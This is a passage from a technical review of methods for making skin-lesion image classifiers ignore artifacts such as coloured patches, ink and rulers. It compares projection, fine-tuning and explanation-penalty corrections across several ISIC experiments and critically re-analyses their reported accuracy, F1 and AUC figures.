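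The recovery is less impressive than it looks, because the projection removes the same direction that the poisoning added. Any multiple of *v* added to *a* drops out of the formula, whether or not *v* has anything to do with patches. Anders and colleagues recognise this problem, so they also checked what the CAV represented.

The last figures give some idea of the side effects, because they show roughly what the projection would do to unpoisoned images. The true diagnosis lost only 0.01 at layers 4 and 10, but 0.14 at the input layer. This is a weak test for damage, because the network had trained on most of these images, and its predictions on them were so confident that even a large loss of evidence might barely change them.

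The team compared heatmaps of three moles with real patches, showing how much each part of the image contributed to the answer. At layer 10, the patches contributed less after the projection and the moles contributed more. At layer 4, the moles sometimes lost influence along with the patches. This supports the choice of the deeper layer, but three images can't show how many diagnoses changed, and the test included no melanomas with a pasted patch.

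### Removing three artifacts at once

Bareeva and colleagues tested the side effects on clean test images from ISIC 2019. They removed coloured patches, ink and "reflections" (bright spots from the lamp) together. They applied the projection after the last convolutional layer, using their best CAVs, which were pattern CAVs from pasted pairs.

The artifact directions were not perpendicular to everything else. In ResNet-18, clean images varied considerably along the reflection CAV. Some clean images with pale skin or white areas scored very high on it, and such areas may matter for the diagnosis. The CAVs of all three artifacts also overlapped with the average directions of the diagnoses.

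The team plots these overlaps for ISIC without giving the values, but gives them for a set of synthetic bird pictures with ten artifacts. In that set, cosines between an artifact and a class were as high as 0.90. Projecting out all ten artifacts reduced EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean bird pictures from 86.6% to 10.7%, which is about what guessing among ten classes would give.

The damage on ISIC 2019 was also severe. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then F1 on clean images, both in per cent.

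| Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 79.5 / 73.2 | 63.8 / 30.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 83.3 / 79.4 | 61.0 / 21.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 / 82.0 | 51.5 / 8.5 |

F1 fell much further than accuracy because F1 gives every diagnosis equal weight. About half of the images in ISIC 2019 show ordinary moles, so a network that recognises little besides moles can still have respectable accuracy.

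After correction, EfficientNet-B0 was probably calling nearly every lesion a mole, including melanomas. If 51.5% of the clean test images are moles, a network that calls every image a mole has an accuracy of 51.5%. Its F1 is 0.68 for moles and 0 for the other seven diagnoses, which averages to 8.5%. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy and average F1 match these numbers.

One possible reason for this is the reference point *z*. Bareeva and colleagues took their clean comparison images from the diagnoses associated with each artifact, which were ordinary moles and benign keratosis. If *z* came from the same images, the projection would give every lesion the value of a typical benign one along the removed directions. This would push other lesions towards the benign classes if those directions encode diagnosis as well as artifacts.

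### Correcting only some images

Most of this damage falls on images that didn't need correcting. Bareeva and colleagues therefore proposed Reactive Class Artifact Compensation (R-ClArC), which applies the projection only under certain conditions. The network first processes the image as usual, and a rule then selects which artifacts, if any, to remove. If it selects any, the later layers run again on the projected activation. Otherwise, the original prediction is kept. The same approach could be combined with other methods for removing linear directions, such as INLP and LEACE.

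They tested two conditions and their combination:

- **Predicted diagnosis.** If the network says "mole", remove patches and ink. If it says "benign keratosis", remove ink and reflections.
- **Detected artifact.** A separate SVM for each artifact looks for it in the activations, and the projection removes only the artifacts it finds.
- **Both.** Remove an artifact only if the detector finds it and the predicted diagnosis is one that goes with it.

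On the same clean images, accuracy and F1 were now close to those of the uncorrected networks:

| Network | Uncorrected | Diagnosis | Detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 79.5 / 73.2 | 78.2 / 72.4 | 79.2 / 72.4 | 79.2 / 73.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 83.3 / 79.4 | 83.3 / 79.1 | 83.0 / 79.0 | 83.0 / 79.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 / 82.0 | 78.6 / 71.6 | 83.5 / 79.8 | 84.4 / 81.2 |

This is a large improvement over P-ClArC, but it was expected, because a correction that leaves clean images alone can't hurt them. A correction that did nothing would score best on clean images. The harder question is how the correction affects images that contain an artifact.

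The test set probably contained only 56 images with natural artifacts, since every accuracy that Bareeva and colleagues report for these images corresponds to a whole number out of 56. With the detector condition, VGG16 went from 44 correct to 46 and ResNet-18 from 45 to 46, changes too small to mean anything.

EfficientNet-B0 went from 47 correct to 34, with an F1 of 18.9%, and P-ClArC gave the same two figures. These again fit a network that labels every image a mole, which would have an F1 of 18.9% if 34 of the 56 images are moles and the rest belong to three other diagnoses. If so, the detector protected the clean images, but the artifact images got the full damage. The network would then be labeling every image with a patch as a mole, which is the shortcut the correction was meant to remove.

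Some loss on natural artifact images would be acceptable, since a network that stops using patches should become less sure that lesions with patches are moles. But its errors should differ from these errors.

Heatmaps also suggest that the networks continued to use the artifacts. The team measured artifact relevance with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which traces a network's score back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. In VGG16, artifact relevance on the natural images was 18.3% before correction, 15.1% after P-ClArC and 17.2% in the combined condition. The other two networks started at about 10% and changed by less than two percentage points. So even P-ClArC, which ruined the diagnoses, removed only a small part of the artifact relevance.

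### When the conditions fail

Each condition can apply the projection to images that don't need it or miss images that do. The diagnosis condition applies it to every image that the network classifies as a mole, with or without a patch. About half of the images are moles, so many clean images still go through the projection, which probably explains why EfficientNet-B0 lost 10 points of F1 with this condition.

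Conditional correction can also miss the errors that matter. It suits patches fairly well, because a patch beside a melanoma may lead the network to predict "mole", which triggers the correction. But in the experiment by Winkler and colleagues, ink made a commercial network mistake moles for melanomas. A "melanoma" prediction would not trigger the correction, because Bareeva and colleagues linked ink only to moles and benign keratosis. The condition works only if someone has correctly identified beforehand which diagnoses the artifact favours.

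The detectors looked reliable, with accuracies between 91.8% and 100% on held-out images. An SVM is a sensible choice here, because the task is to separate the two groups rather than to find the direction between them. But a detector can fail when the artifact looks different from the examples it learned from. The team pasted reflections into every test image and measured accuracy again:

| Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Diagnosis | Detector | Both |
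|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |

For VGG16, the projection helped a great deal when it was always on but only a little when it depended on the detector, probably because the detector had learned from natural reflections and missed many of the pasted ones. In this test, R-ClArC was more accurate than the uncorrected networks with the diagnosis condition and with the combination, but the detector alone made ResNet-18 worse. Bareeva and colleagues' statement that R-ClArC consistently beat the uncorrected networks is therefore too broad.

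P-ClArC's high accuracy on VGG16 is also misleading. Its F1 score in this test was 24.3%, compared with 32.1% for the diagnosis condition. Much of the accuracy gain therefore probably came from classifying more lesions as moles.

### Why did another test find almost no damage?

A year earlier, *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023), from the same research group, had tested P-ClArC on ISIC 2019 and found it nearly harmless. The group removed only the coloured patch, and measured F1 on the original test images and on poisoned images with patches pasted in from other pictures. All figures are percentages before and after P-ClArC.

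| Network | F1, original images | F1, poisoned images | Artifact relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 73.9 → 74.0 | 59.7 → 61.8 | 45.5 → 41.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 79.1 → 78.3 | 68.2 → 69.2 | 33.1 → 32.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 81.8 → 82.0 | 72.2 → 73.1 | 45.6 → 41.3 |

P-ClArC also had little benefit. In VGG-16, pasting in patches lowered F1 by 14.2 points, and P-ClArC recovered 2.1 of them. Some of the rest may be unrecoverable, since a pasted patch can cover part of the lesion.

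The team also trained networks on images with an artificial text label in 10% of the melanomas, which gave the networks a much stronger shortcut. With this label on every test image, VGG-16 had an F1 of 7.7% before P-ClArC and 7.6% after it. The F1 scores of the other two networks also changed by only 0.1 points.

The choice of layer doesn't explain why VGG-16 wasn't damaged, because Pahde and colleagues applied the projection at its last convolutional layer in *Reveal to Revise*, as the later study did. They used earlier layers for the other two networks, so the choice of layer may have contributed there. They tried several layers and kept the one with the best validation performance. This favours layers where the projection does little harm, but it could also favour layers where the projection has little effect at all.

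The type of CAV is a better candidate. *Reveal to Revise* used the weights of a linear classifier, while the later study used pattern CAVs. In the example with bright skin, projecting out the classifier's direction leaves 64% of the patch's effect, while projecting out the difference of means removes all of it. But the classifier's direction is also safer for clean images, because it avoids directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons. Such variation makes the two groups harder to separate. Clean images have a standard deviation of 0.33 along the classifier's direction and 0.77 along the true patch direction, so the projection moves them less than half as far. A poor CAV can therefore make the correction look safe because it removes little from the activations, including little of the artifact.

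The measured cosines are consistent with this. For VGG16 and patches, the cosine was 0.235 for an SVM on natural images and 0.588 for a pattern CAV on pasted pairs. The two studies did not use identical networks, but a projection as weak as 0.235 implies would produce roughly the result that *Reveal to Revise* found.

The number of artifacts matters too. The earlier study removed one direction, and the later one removed three, each with its own overlap with the diagnoses. Like the earlier study, Anders and colleagues removed a single SVM direction and saw little change at the deeper layers.

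Another difference is that, in *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues trained the last layers of every network in the comparison for another ten epochs. If the projection was already in place during this training, those layers could have adapted to it, whereas the layers in the later study could not.

None of these experiments changed one factor at a time, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from the better CAVs and how much from removing three artifacts together. A simple test missing from these experiments would be to project a single pattern CAV for the patch out of VGG16's last convolutional layer, then measure F1 on clean images and on images with pasted patches. If F1 on clean images stayed about the same, the damage in the three-artifact experiment probably came more from removing too much at once than from projection itself.

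## Can fine-tuning make a classifier ignore an artifact direction?

Projecting the artifact direction out of an activation gives later layers values they never trained on. Fine-tuning can instead leave the direction in place and retrain those layers until they stop responding to it. The layers can also learn to use other evidence in place of the artifact.

### Adding the artifact to every image

Anders and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC), alongside P-ClArC. It uses the same formula, but *z* is the mean activation of images with the artifact. Every training image therefore gets as much of the artifact direction as an average image with a patch. Retraining is essential here because the network would otherwise tend to give every image the diagnosis that goes with the artifact, as Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find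 Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

During fine-tuning, the component along the CAV *v* is the same in all images, so the network can't use it to tell melanomas from moles. But the network also gets no training in how to respond when the component varies, as it will once the network uses ordinary activations again.

Suppose fine-tuning updates only a linear last layer. A patch adds 1 to the component along *v* and lowers the score *w*·*a* + *b* by 3, so *w*·*v* = −3. A-ClArC gives every clean image this component, which lowers their scores by 3. Training can restore the scores by raising *w*·*v* or *b*. Because the component is exactly 1, each training step changes both by the same amount. If the other weights stay the same, both rise by 1.5, which restores the training scores. On ordinary images, however, a patch still lowers the score by 1.5, half its original effect.

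### Penalizing the response

Dreyer and colleagues also argue that A-ClArC may unlearn an artifact only partly, because it acts on the activations and not on the network's response to them. Their method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), adds a term to the training loss:

*L* = *L*(diagnosis) + λ(∇*f* · *v*)².

Here *f* is the network's output score, and the gradient ∇*f* lists how much the score would change if each number in the activation rose slightly. The dot product of ∇*f* and *v* is the slope of the score along the artifact direction. Squaring this slope penalizes rises and falls equally, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to ordinary diagnostic errors.

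In the linear example, the gradient is *w*, so the penalty is λ(*w*·*v*)², or 9λ at the start. Raising *b* doesn't reduce the penalty, which disappears only when *w*·*v* reaches zero. This has the same effect as projecting *v* out of the activations, except that the other weights train at the same time and can make up for some of the medical evidence lost along *v*.

If several layers follow the one with the CAV, the slope of the score along the CAV can differ from image to image. The penalty flattens the score near the training activations, but adding a patch moves an activation a long way along the CAV, and the score could still change over that distance.

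The layers up to and including the one with the CAV must stay frozen, because researchers estimate *v* only once, from the activations those layers produce. If *v* = (1, 0) and those layers could still train, they might start to represent a patch as (0, 1) instead. The penalty would then fall to zero, but the network would still use the patch.

### Correcting only some diagnoses

A network with eight diagnoses has eight output scores, which RR-ClArC must combine. Dreyer and colleagues multiply each score by a weight *m*, add the results, and penalize the slope of the sum. A weight of 0 exempts a diagnosis from the correction.

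Setting all weights to 1 can hide a shortcut. If a patch raises the score for "mole" by 2 and lowers the score for "melanoma" by 2, the two slopes cancel and the penalty is zero. The team therefore gives each score a random weight of +1 or −1 for each image. In this example, the combined slope is then 0 half the time and ±4 otherwise, so the squared slope averages 8, which is 2² + 2². In general, the squared slope averages to the sum of the individual squared slopes, so opposite slopes don't cancel on average.

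Correcting only particular diagnoses makes sense when a feature is an artifact for one class but useful evidence for another. The team tested this on ordinary photographs by adding a timestamp to pictures of tench, a kind of fish. Making every class ignore the timestamp reduced accuracy on related classes such as digital clocks, while correcting only the "tench" class did not.

They didn't run this test on skin images, where the weights need to be chosen carefully because probabilities depend on the differences between scores. In the patch example, the patch multiplies the odds of "mole" over "melanoma" by e⁴, or about 55. If the correction covers only the "mole" score, the patch still lowers the "melanoma" score and multiplies the odds by e², or about 7. Weights of +1 for "mole" and −1 for "melanoma" would penalize the difference directly.

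### The hidden-message test

For their ISIC 2019 experiment, Dreyer and colleagues used the barely visible pixel message from their comparison of CAVs. They added it to 8% of the melanoma images, or 12.5% for ResNet-18, so that the networks learned to associate it with melanoma. They then fine-tuned every network for ten epochs, using pattern CAVs at the last convolutional layer. The table gives percentage accuracy over the eight diagnoses, first on clean test images and then with the message in every test image.

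| Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |

RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with the message in all three networks. On clean images, it lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy by 5.5 points, with standard errors below one point, although the team writes that the method did not significantly hurt clean accuracy.

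The previous section left open whether better CAVs or the removal of three artifacts at once caused the damage. For the P-ClArC column, the team projected out a single pattern CAV, which made EfficientNet-B0 useless but barely affected VGG-16. So removing one direction can be enough to ruin a network, at least for this artifact. Fine-tuning with the same CAV at the same layer did far less harm, probably because the later layers could adapt.

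The team also measured the average size of the slope along the CAV. A-ClArC left 58% of it in VGG-16 and about 20% in the other two networks, which fits the idea that it unlearns only part of the response. RR-ClArC left between 1% and 3%, which is less impressive than it sounds because RR-ClArC trains the network to reduce this slope. After RR-ClArC, VGG-16 had almost no slope left, but the message still lowered its accuracy by 17 points. Either the message also changed the activations in other directions, or the score was flat only close to the training activations.

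A hidden message is also an unusual substitute for a patch, because it covers the whole image and the researchers controlled which images contained it.

### Real patches, rulers and ink

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues applied RR-ClArC to the naturally occurring artifacts in ISIC 2019. They corrected each artifact separately and compared pattern CAVs with CAVs from linear classifiers (SVM, lasso, ridge and logistic regression). To test the corrected networks, they cut artifacts out of real images and pasted them into all the test images.

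The table below shows the results for VGG16 in per cent. The last column, artifact relevance, is the share of the explanation heatmap that falls on the patch.

| CAV | Accuracy with patch | Accuracy with ruler | Accuracy with ink | Patch relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 75 | 72 | 75 | 51 |
| Lasso | 77 | 77 | 75 | 49 |
| Ridge | 76 | 77 | 75 | 50 |
| Logistic | 78 | 75 | 75 | 43 |
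| SVM | 78 | 74 | 75 | 46 |
| Pattern | 79 | 79 | 75 | 31 |

Accuracy on clean images was 83% before correction and 81% or 82% afterwards. With the pattern CAV, the network recovered about half of the accuracy it had lost to patches, more than half of what it had lost to rulers, and none of what it had lost to ink.

The type of CAV affected the heatmaps more than it affected accuracy. On images with patches, accuracy was only one point higher with the pattern CAV than with the SVM CAV, a difference within the margin of error, but the pattern CAV reduced patch relevance much more.

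The other two networks hardly benefited. A pasted patch lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 84% to 79%, and accuracy on patched images stayed at 79% with every type of CAV. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 87% to 82%, and the four classifier CAVs changed neither figure. The pattern CAV lowered both, to 84% on clean images and 79% on images with patches. Patch relevance stayed at 26% in ResNet-18 and fell only from 37% to 34% in EfficientNet-B0.

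Pahde and colleagues suggest that patches had little influence on these two networks to begin with, and that their automatic method for cutting out artifacts makes errors. λ may also matter. They used validation images to pick it from a range of 10⁵ to 5 × 10⁹. The chosen values never exceeded 5 × 10⁶ for ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, while they lay between 10⁷ and 10⁹ for VGG16. ResNet-18 may therefore have received almost no correction.

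The same network did respond to a stronger penalty. In networks trained on melanoma images with a timestamp, correction with a pattern CAV and λ = 5 × 10⁹ raised ResNet-18's accuracy on timestamped images from 54% to 73% but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%. VGG16 improved more, from 28% to 69%, and lost two points on clean images. With an SVM instead of the pattern CAV, VGG16 reached only 36% on timestamped images.

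Another possible explanation for EfficientNet-B0's loss on real patches is that the penalized direction did not represent the patch. Bareeva and colleagues found that, in their version of this network, a pattern CAV from natural images had a cosine similarity of about zero with the effect of a patch. Penalizing such a direction would suppress something other than the patch, which would worsen performance on clean images without improving it on images with patches.

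### Editing a layer with a few cleaned images

RR-ClArC needs a set of images with artifact labels and a full round of fine-tuning. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a network with only a handful of image pairs. Each pair consists of an image with a patch and a copy in which skin from elsewhere in the picture covers the patch.

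Their method needs no CAV. A layer multiplies its input *k* by a matrix of weights *W*. Let *k*\* be the input that the patched image produces. The method changes the weights to

*W*′ = *W* + *u*(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ,

and chooses the vector *u* so that *W*′*k*\* comes as close as possible to the layer's output for the cleaned copy. The matrix *C* describes how the layer's inputs vary together across many images. For any other input *k*, the output changes by *u* times the number *k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*. This number is small for inputs that have little in common with *k*\* once *C* has accounted for the usual correlations, so the edit should leave most clean images alone.

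To choose which layer to edit, the method follows the change in the network's prediction from the patched image to the cleaned one, estimates how much of that change an edit to each layer could influence, and picks the layer with the highest estimate. The "dynamic" version repeats this until the gap between the two predictions is small enough or overall accuracy has dropped by a set amount (5% for ISIC). The "static" version always edits the final layer.

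Yang and colleagues compared both methods with A-ClArC and with ordinary fine-tuning on cleaned images, using an EfficientNet-B4 that classifies ISIC images as benign or malignant. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Method | Cleaned images | Overall | Clean | Patched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | – | 79.0 | 61.5 | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 79.5 | 62.0 | 83.0 | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 80.5 | 53.0 | 64.5 | 11.5 |
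| A-ClArC | 20 | 79.5 | 54.5 | 59.5 | 5.0 |
| Static edit | 10 | 79.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 4.5 |
| Dynamic edit | 10 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 1.5 |

Correction should lower accuracy on patched images, because the uncorrected network was getting many of them right by relying on the patch. Fine-tuning on 20 cleaned images and A-ClArC both narrowed the gap but reduced accuracy on clean images. The dynamic edit nearly closed the gap with half as many cleaned images, and lowered accuracy on clean images by only half a point.

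Every accuracy is a multiple of half a percentage point, so each set probably had only 200 images. The dynamic edit's lead over A-ClArC on clean images would then be 13 images, and the difference between the two gaps would be 7. The comparison also puts A-ClArC at a disadvantage, because it had only 20 cleaned images here, whereas Dreyer and colleagues fine-tuned it on their training set. The table shows which method does best with very little data, and A-ClArC might do better with more.

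A gap of zero may not be the right target either. Nauta and colleagues painted over the patches in images of benign lesions and found that these lesions were still easier to classify than other benign lesions. If the clean and patched sets show different lesions, a network that ignores patches should still do somewhat better on the patched set. In the team's tests on ordinary photographs, both sets contain only the class that goes with the artifact. If this is also true for ISIC, both columns show specificity, and the test does not measure how the network classifies a melanoma with a patch beside it.

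### Do the results repeat?

Delzer and Bender re-implemented RR-ClArC and P-ClArC and compared them on five image collections, none of which contains skin lesions. They left out A-ClArC because it is very similar to P-ClArC. Two of the collections are medical. One shows breast tissue from two hospitals whose images differ in colour, and the other shows ovarian follicles, whose size correlates with their stage of growth. The other three are a set of synthetic squares and two sets of celebrity portraits.

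Every collection except the follicles came in two versions with different correlations between shortcut and label, for nine tests in total. In these versions, the researchers deliberately kept the data scarce, with 800 training and 200 validation images, and only eight training images for the rarest combination of class and shortcut. They averaged accuracy over the four combinations so that high accuracy on the common ones could not hide failures on the rare ones.

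When the researchers supplied the correct shortcut labels, RR-ClArC improved on the uncorrected network in eight of the nine tests and beat P-ClArC in eight. This supports the ranking that Dreyer and colleagues reported. But the size of the gain varied enormously, from less than 2 points to more than 28. The results on medical images were:

| Test | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
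| Breast tissue, shortcut tied to both classes | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 |
| Breast tissue, shortcut rare in one class | 75.4 | 81.5 | 75.1 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 |

RR-ClArC gave the best result of the three methods in the first row but no improvement in the second, although the tissue and hospitals were the same. It also depended on good labels. When the researchers got the labels by clustering heatmaps instead, its accuracy on follicles dropped to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected network.

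The results are probably uneven in part because the researchers had to choose settings such as λ with only two validation images for each of the rarest combinations. Classifying one more of these images correctly raises the accuracy for that combination by 50 percentage points and the average over four combinations by 12.5. A lucky guess on a single image could therefore decide which version of the network they kept.

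The problem is worse for coloured patches in ISIC, because no malignant images contain them. RR-ClArC can still run, since the benign images include examples with and without patches from which to compute the CAV. But choosing λ by its effect on melanomas with patches requires pasting patches onto melanoma images, and the choice then depends on how closely the pasted patches resemble real ones.

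## What happens when training penalizes attention to artifact pixels?

RR-ClArC adapts an older idea. A patch occupies a known part of the picture, so training can penalize a network for using the pixels there, without any direction in activation space. Methods of this kind add a second term to the training loss:

*L* = *L*(diagnosis) + λ*L*(explanation).

Only the second term differs from RR-ClArC. It measures how far an explanation of the network's answer is from the one the researchers want, which gives no importance to pixels inside a mask marking the artifact.

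### Penalizing gradients: RRR

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the gradient as the explanation, that is, how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a network with two diagnoses, their method, RRR, adds this penalty for each image:

*L*(explanation) = Σ (*M*ᵢ · ∂/∂*x*ᵢ [log *p* + log(1 − *p*)])².

Here *x*ᵢ is the value of pixel *i*, and *M*ᵢ is 1 on the artifact and 0 elsewhere. Let *z* be the score that the network converts into *p*. The derivative of the sum in square brackets with respect to *z* is 1 − 2*p*, so each artifact pixel adds (1 − 2*p*)²(∂*z*/∂*x*ᵢ)² to the penalty. For given values of ∂*z*/∂*x*ᵢ, the penalty is therefore close to its maximum when the network confidently calls a patched mole benign, and zero when *p* is 0.5.

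Ross and colleagues recommend a λ that makes the two terms of the loss similar in size. They tested RRR on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. Each digit had its own shade of square in the training images, but the shades were random in the test images. An uncorrected network got 55% of the test digits right, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested without squares. When Rieger and colleagues repeated the test, RRR raised accuracy from 60% to 99%.

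Like RR-ClArC, though, RRR controls only the model's response to small changes. Suppose a patch lowers *z* by 3, but making its colour slightly paler or stronger doesn't change *z*. The gradient on the patch is then zero, so the penalty is zero too, even though removing the patch would raise *z* by 3.

### Penalizing the contribution of the whole patch: CDEP

Rieger and colleagues proposed contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). Contextual decomposition splits the network's score into β, the contribution of a chosen group of pixels, and γ, the contribution of everything else. In a linear layer, β is the sum of each chosen pixel's value times its weight. The method carries both parts through the network layer by layer, and at the output they add up to the final score. CDEP converts β for the patch into a number between 0 and 1 and penalizes its distance from zero.

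In the example above, β could reflect the full effect of the patch even though the gradient is zero. Rieger and colleagues give some evidence for this advantage in a test with coloured digits. Each digit had its own colour in training, and the test images inverted the colours. RRR left accuracy at 0.2%, while CDEP raised it to 31%, which is still poor but better than guessing among ten digits.

The two methods also differ in the time and memory they need. RRR has to compute the gradient of a gradient, which takes a lot of memory in a large network. CDEP needs only the forward pass and ordinary backpropagation, and can skip the gradients of frozen layers. On the small network for digits with grey squares, where no layers were frozen, CDEP was slower than RRR (17 seconds per pass through the data, against 11) and used more memory. CDEP has the advantage when only the last layers of a big network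 are fine-tuned, as Rieger and colleagues did with skin images.

### Where the masks come from

Because drawing masks by hand on thousands of photographs would take too long, Rieger and colleagues used a standard algorithm to divide each image into segments of similar colour. They kept the segments whose average colour was far from what they call typical Caucasian skin. This works for bright stickers on light skin, but on dark skin it might mark the skin itself. The researchers noticed that CDEP removed less attention from patches closer in colour to light skin, perhaps because the network had more trouble identifying them.

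In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues made the masks from a concept activation vector (CAV). They took the dot product of an image's activation and the CAV, which measures how much of the artifact direction the image contains. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation then traces that value back to the pixels, and a threshold turns the resulting heatmap into a mask. People only have to label which images contain the artifact, not where it is.

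### The first test on ISIC images

Rieger and colleagues trained the last layers of a VGG16 network on the images they had downloaded from the archive. They compared RRR and CDEP with ordinary training and with the much simpler correction of removing every image with a patch from the training set. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
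|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without patched images | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP has the best score in every column, but it beats the simple correction of leaving out patched images by only 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1. The standard deviations were as high as 0.006 and 0.012, so with three runs the difference isn't convincing. Leaving out patched images needs no masks, λ or new loss. It discards nearly half of the benign images, but this seems to have done little harm.

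Both corrections did slightly better than ordinary training when tested on images without patches. Without a correction, a network can recognise half of the benign images by their patches, so it may learn less about lesions. Neither correction addressed the other shortcuts. Heatmaps showed that the network trained with CDEP still used rulers, which had no mask and therefore no penalty.

### Why AUC can't show whether the patch still matters

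No malignant image in Rieger and colleagues' data has a patch, which limits what can be learned from the higher AUC on all images. They took the higher AUC as a sign that the network generalizes better to all examples.

Let *s* be the share of benign images with a patch. When AUC compares a random malignant image with a random benign one, the benign image has a patch with probability *s* and none with probability 1 − *s*, so

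AUC(all) = *s* × AUC(patched) + (1 − *s*) × AUC(unpatched).

AUC(patched) compares malignant images with patched benign ones, and AUC(unpatched) compares them with the other benign ones. The table gives the first and last of these three AUCs, and the counts by Nauta and colleagues put *s* at about 0.465. For CDEP, this gives

AUC(patched) = (0.94 − 0.535 × 0.89) / 0.465 ≈ 1.00.

The result is also about 1.00 for ordinary training and about 0.99 for both RRR and the network trained without patched images. Rounding in the table could shift these values by up to 0.02, so they are effectively the same. If *s* is 0.5, the four values lie between 0.97 and 0.99.

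Every network ranks nearly all malignant images above nearly all patched moles. A network that relies heavily on patches would do this, but a network that never saw a patch in training did it too. Patched moles are easier to recognise as benign even without the patch, so we would expect a near-perfect AUC(patched) whether or not CDEP stopped the network from using patches.

According to the formula, CDEP's entire AUC gain, from 0.93 to 0.94, came from unpatched images. Its AUC on those images was 0.02 higher than with ordinary training, and 0.535 × 0.02 is about 0.01.

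F1 is hardly more informative. F1 for the malignant class does not count benign images that the network classifies correctly, so at a fixed threshold, adding patched moles to the test can lower F1 through false alarms but cannot raise it. When they were added, F1 stayed the same for ordinary training and fell by 0.01 for CDEP. The CDEP network might have made slightly less confident predictions on patched moles, but the drop is within the variation between runs.

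The obvious way to settle the question is to put a patch beside a melanoma and see whether the score changes.

### A test with pasted patches

*Reveal to Revise*, which found P-ClArC nearly harmless on ISIC 2019, also tested A-ClArC, CDEP and RRR on the images with pasted patches. For CDEP and RRR, Pahde and colleagues tried values of λ from 1 to 10,000 on each network and kept the one that performed best on validation images. They did not apply CDEP to EfficientNet-B0 because the existing code was incompatible with that network.

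Each cell below gives artifact relevance, F1 with pasted patches, and F1 on the original test images, all in per cent.

| Network | Uncorrected | A-ClArC | CDEP | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 45.5 / 59.7 / 73.9 | 42.8 / 62.4 / 70.3 | 23.7 / 62.8 / 73.9 | 14.3 / 64.2 / 71.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 33.1 / 68.2 / 79.1 | 32.9 / 70.1 / 78.3 | 25.4 / 71.5 / 75.9 | 30.3 / 70.4 / 79.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 45.6 / 72.2 / 81.8 | 45.7 / 72.7 / 81.8 | – | 34.5 / 74.0 / 81.3 |

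RRR gave the most consistent results. It improved F1 on patched images in all three networks and lowered it by at most about two points on the original images. CDEP did better than RRR on patched images in ResNet-18 but lost more than three points on the originals.

The improvements are still small. RRR recovered 4.5 of the 14.2 points that VGG-16 had lost to pasted patches, and about a fifth of the loss in the other two networks. The results have no error margins, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

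The methods differed more on the artificial text label that the team added to some melanoma images. The table cells mean the same as before, but for the text instead of the patch.

| Network | Uncorrected | A-ClArC | CDEP | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.3 / 7.7 / 79.0 | 75.5 / 12.5 / 76.5 | 78.4 / 7.2 / 79.0 | 12.0 / 39.2 / 77.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.6 / 39.0 / 82.1 | 38.4 / 52.9 / 80.5 | 22.2 / 60.9 / 81.6 | 16.9 / 70.4 / 79.1 |
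| EfficientNet-B0 | 63.9 / 38.8 / 84.7 | 65.6 / 72.4 / 81.4 | – | 24.6 / 65.8 / 83.3 |

In VGG-16, only RRR made much difference, and even with RRR, adding the text cut F1 to half its normal value. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the signal from the text was too strong to correct by fine-tuning only the last layers.

### Marker, patch and ruler in turn

The team then used RRR to correct VGG-16 in three rounds, first for ink, then patches, then rulers. They kept the earlier penalties in place so that the network would not start relying on the earlier artifacts again. Each of the first three columns gives the artifact's relevance, followed by F1 with that artifact pasted into the test images.

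| Corrected so far | Ink | Patch | Ruler | F1, original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4 / 61.3 | 45.5 / 59.7 | 24.2 / 60.5 | 73.9 |
| Ink | 13.1 / 61.6 | 35.0 / 61.0 | 21.3 / 60.7 | 73.8 |
| Ink and patch | 12.8 / 61.5 | 16.8 / 63.6 | 16.8 / 61.1 | 73.9 |
| Ink, patch and ruler | 14.6 / 62.0 | 15.7 / 63.4 | 8.5 / 64.0 | 74.0 |

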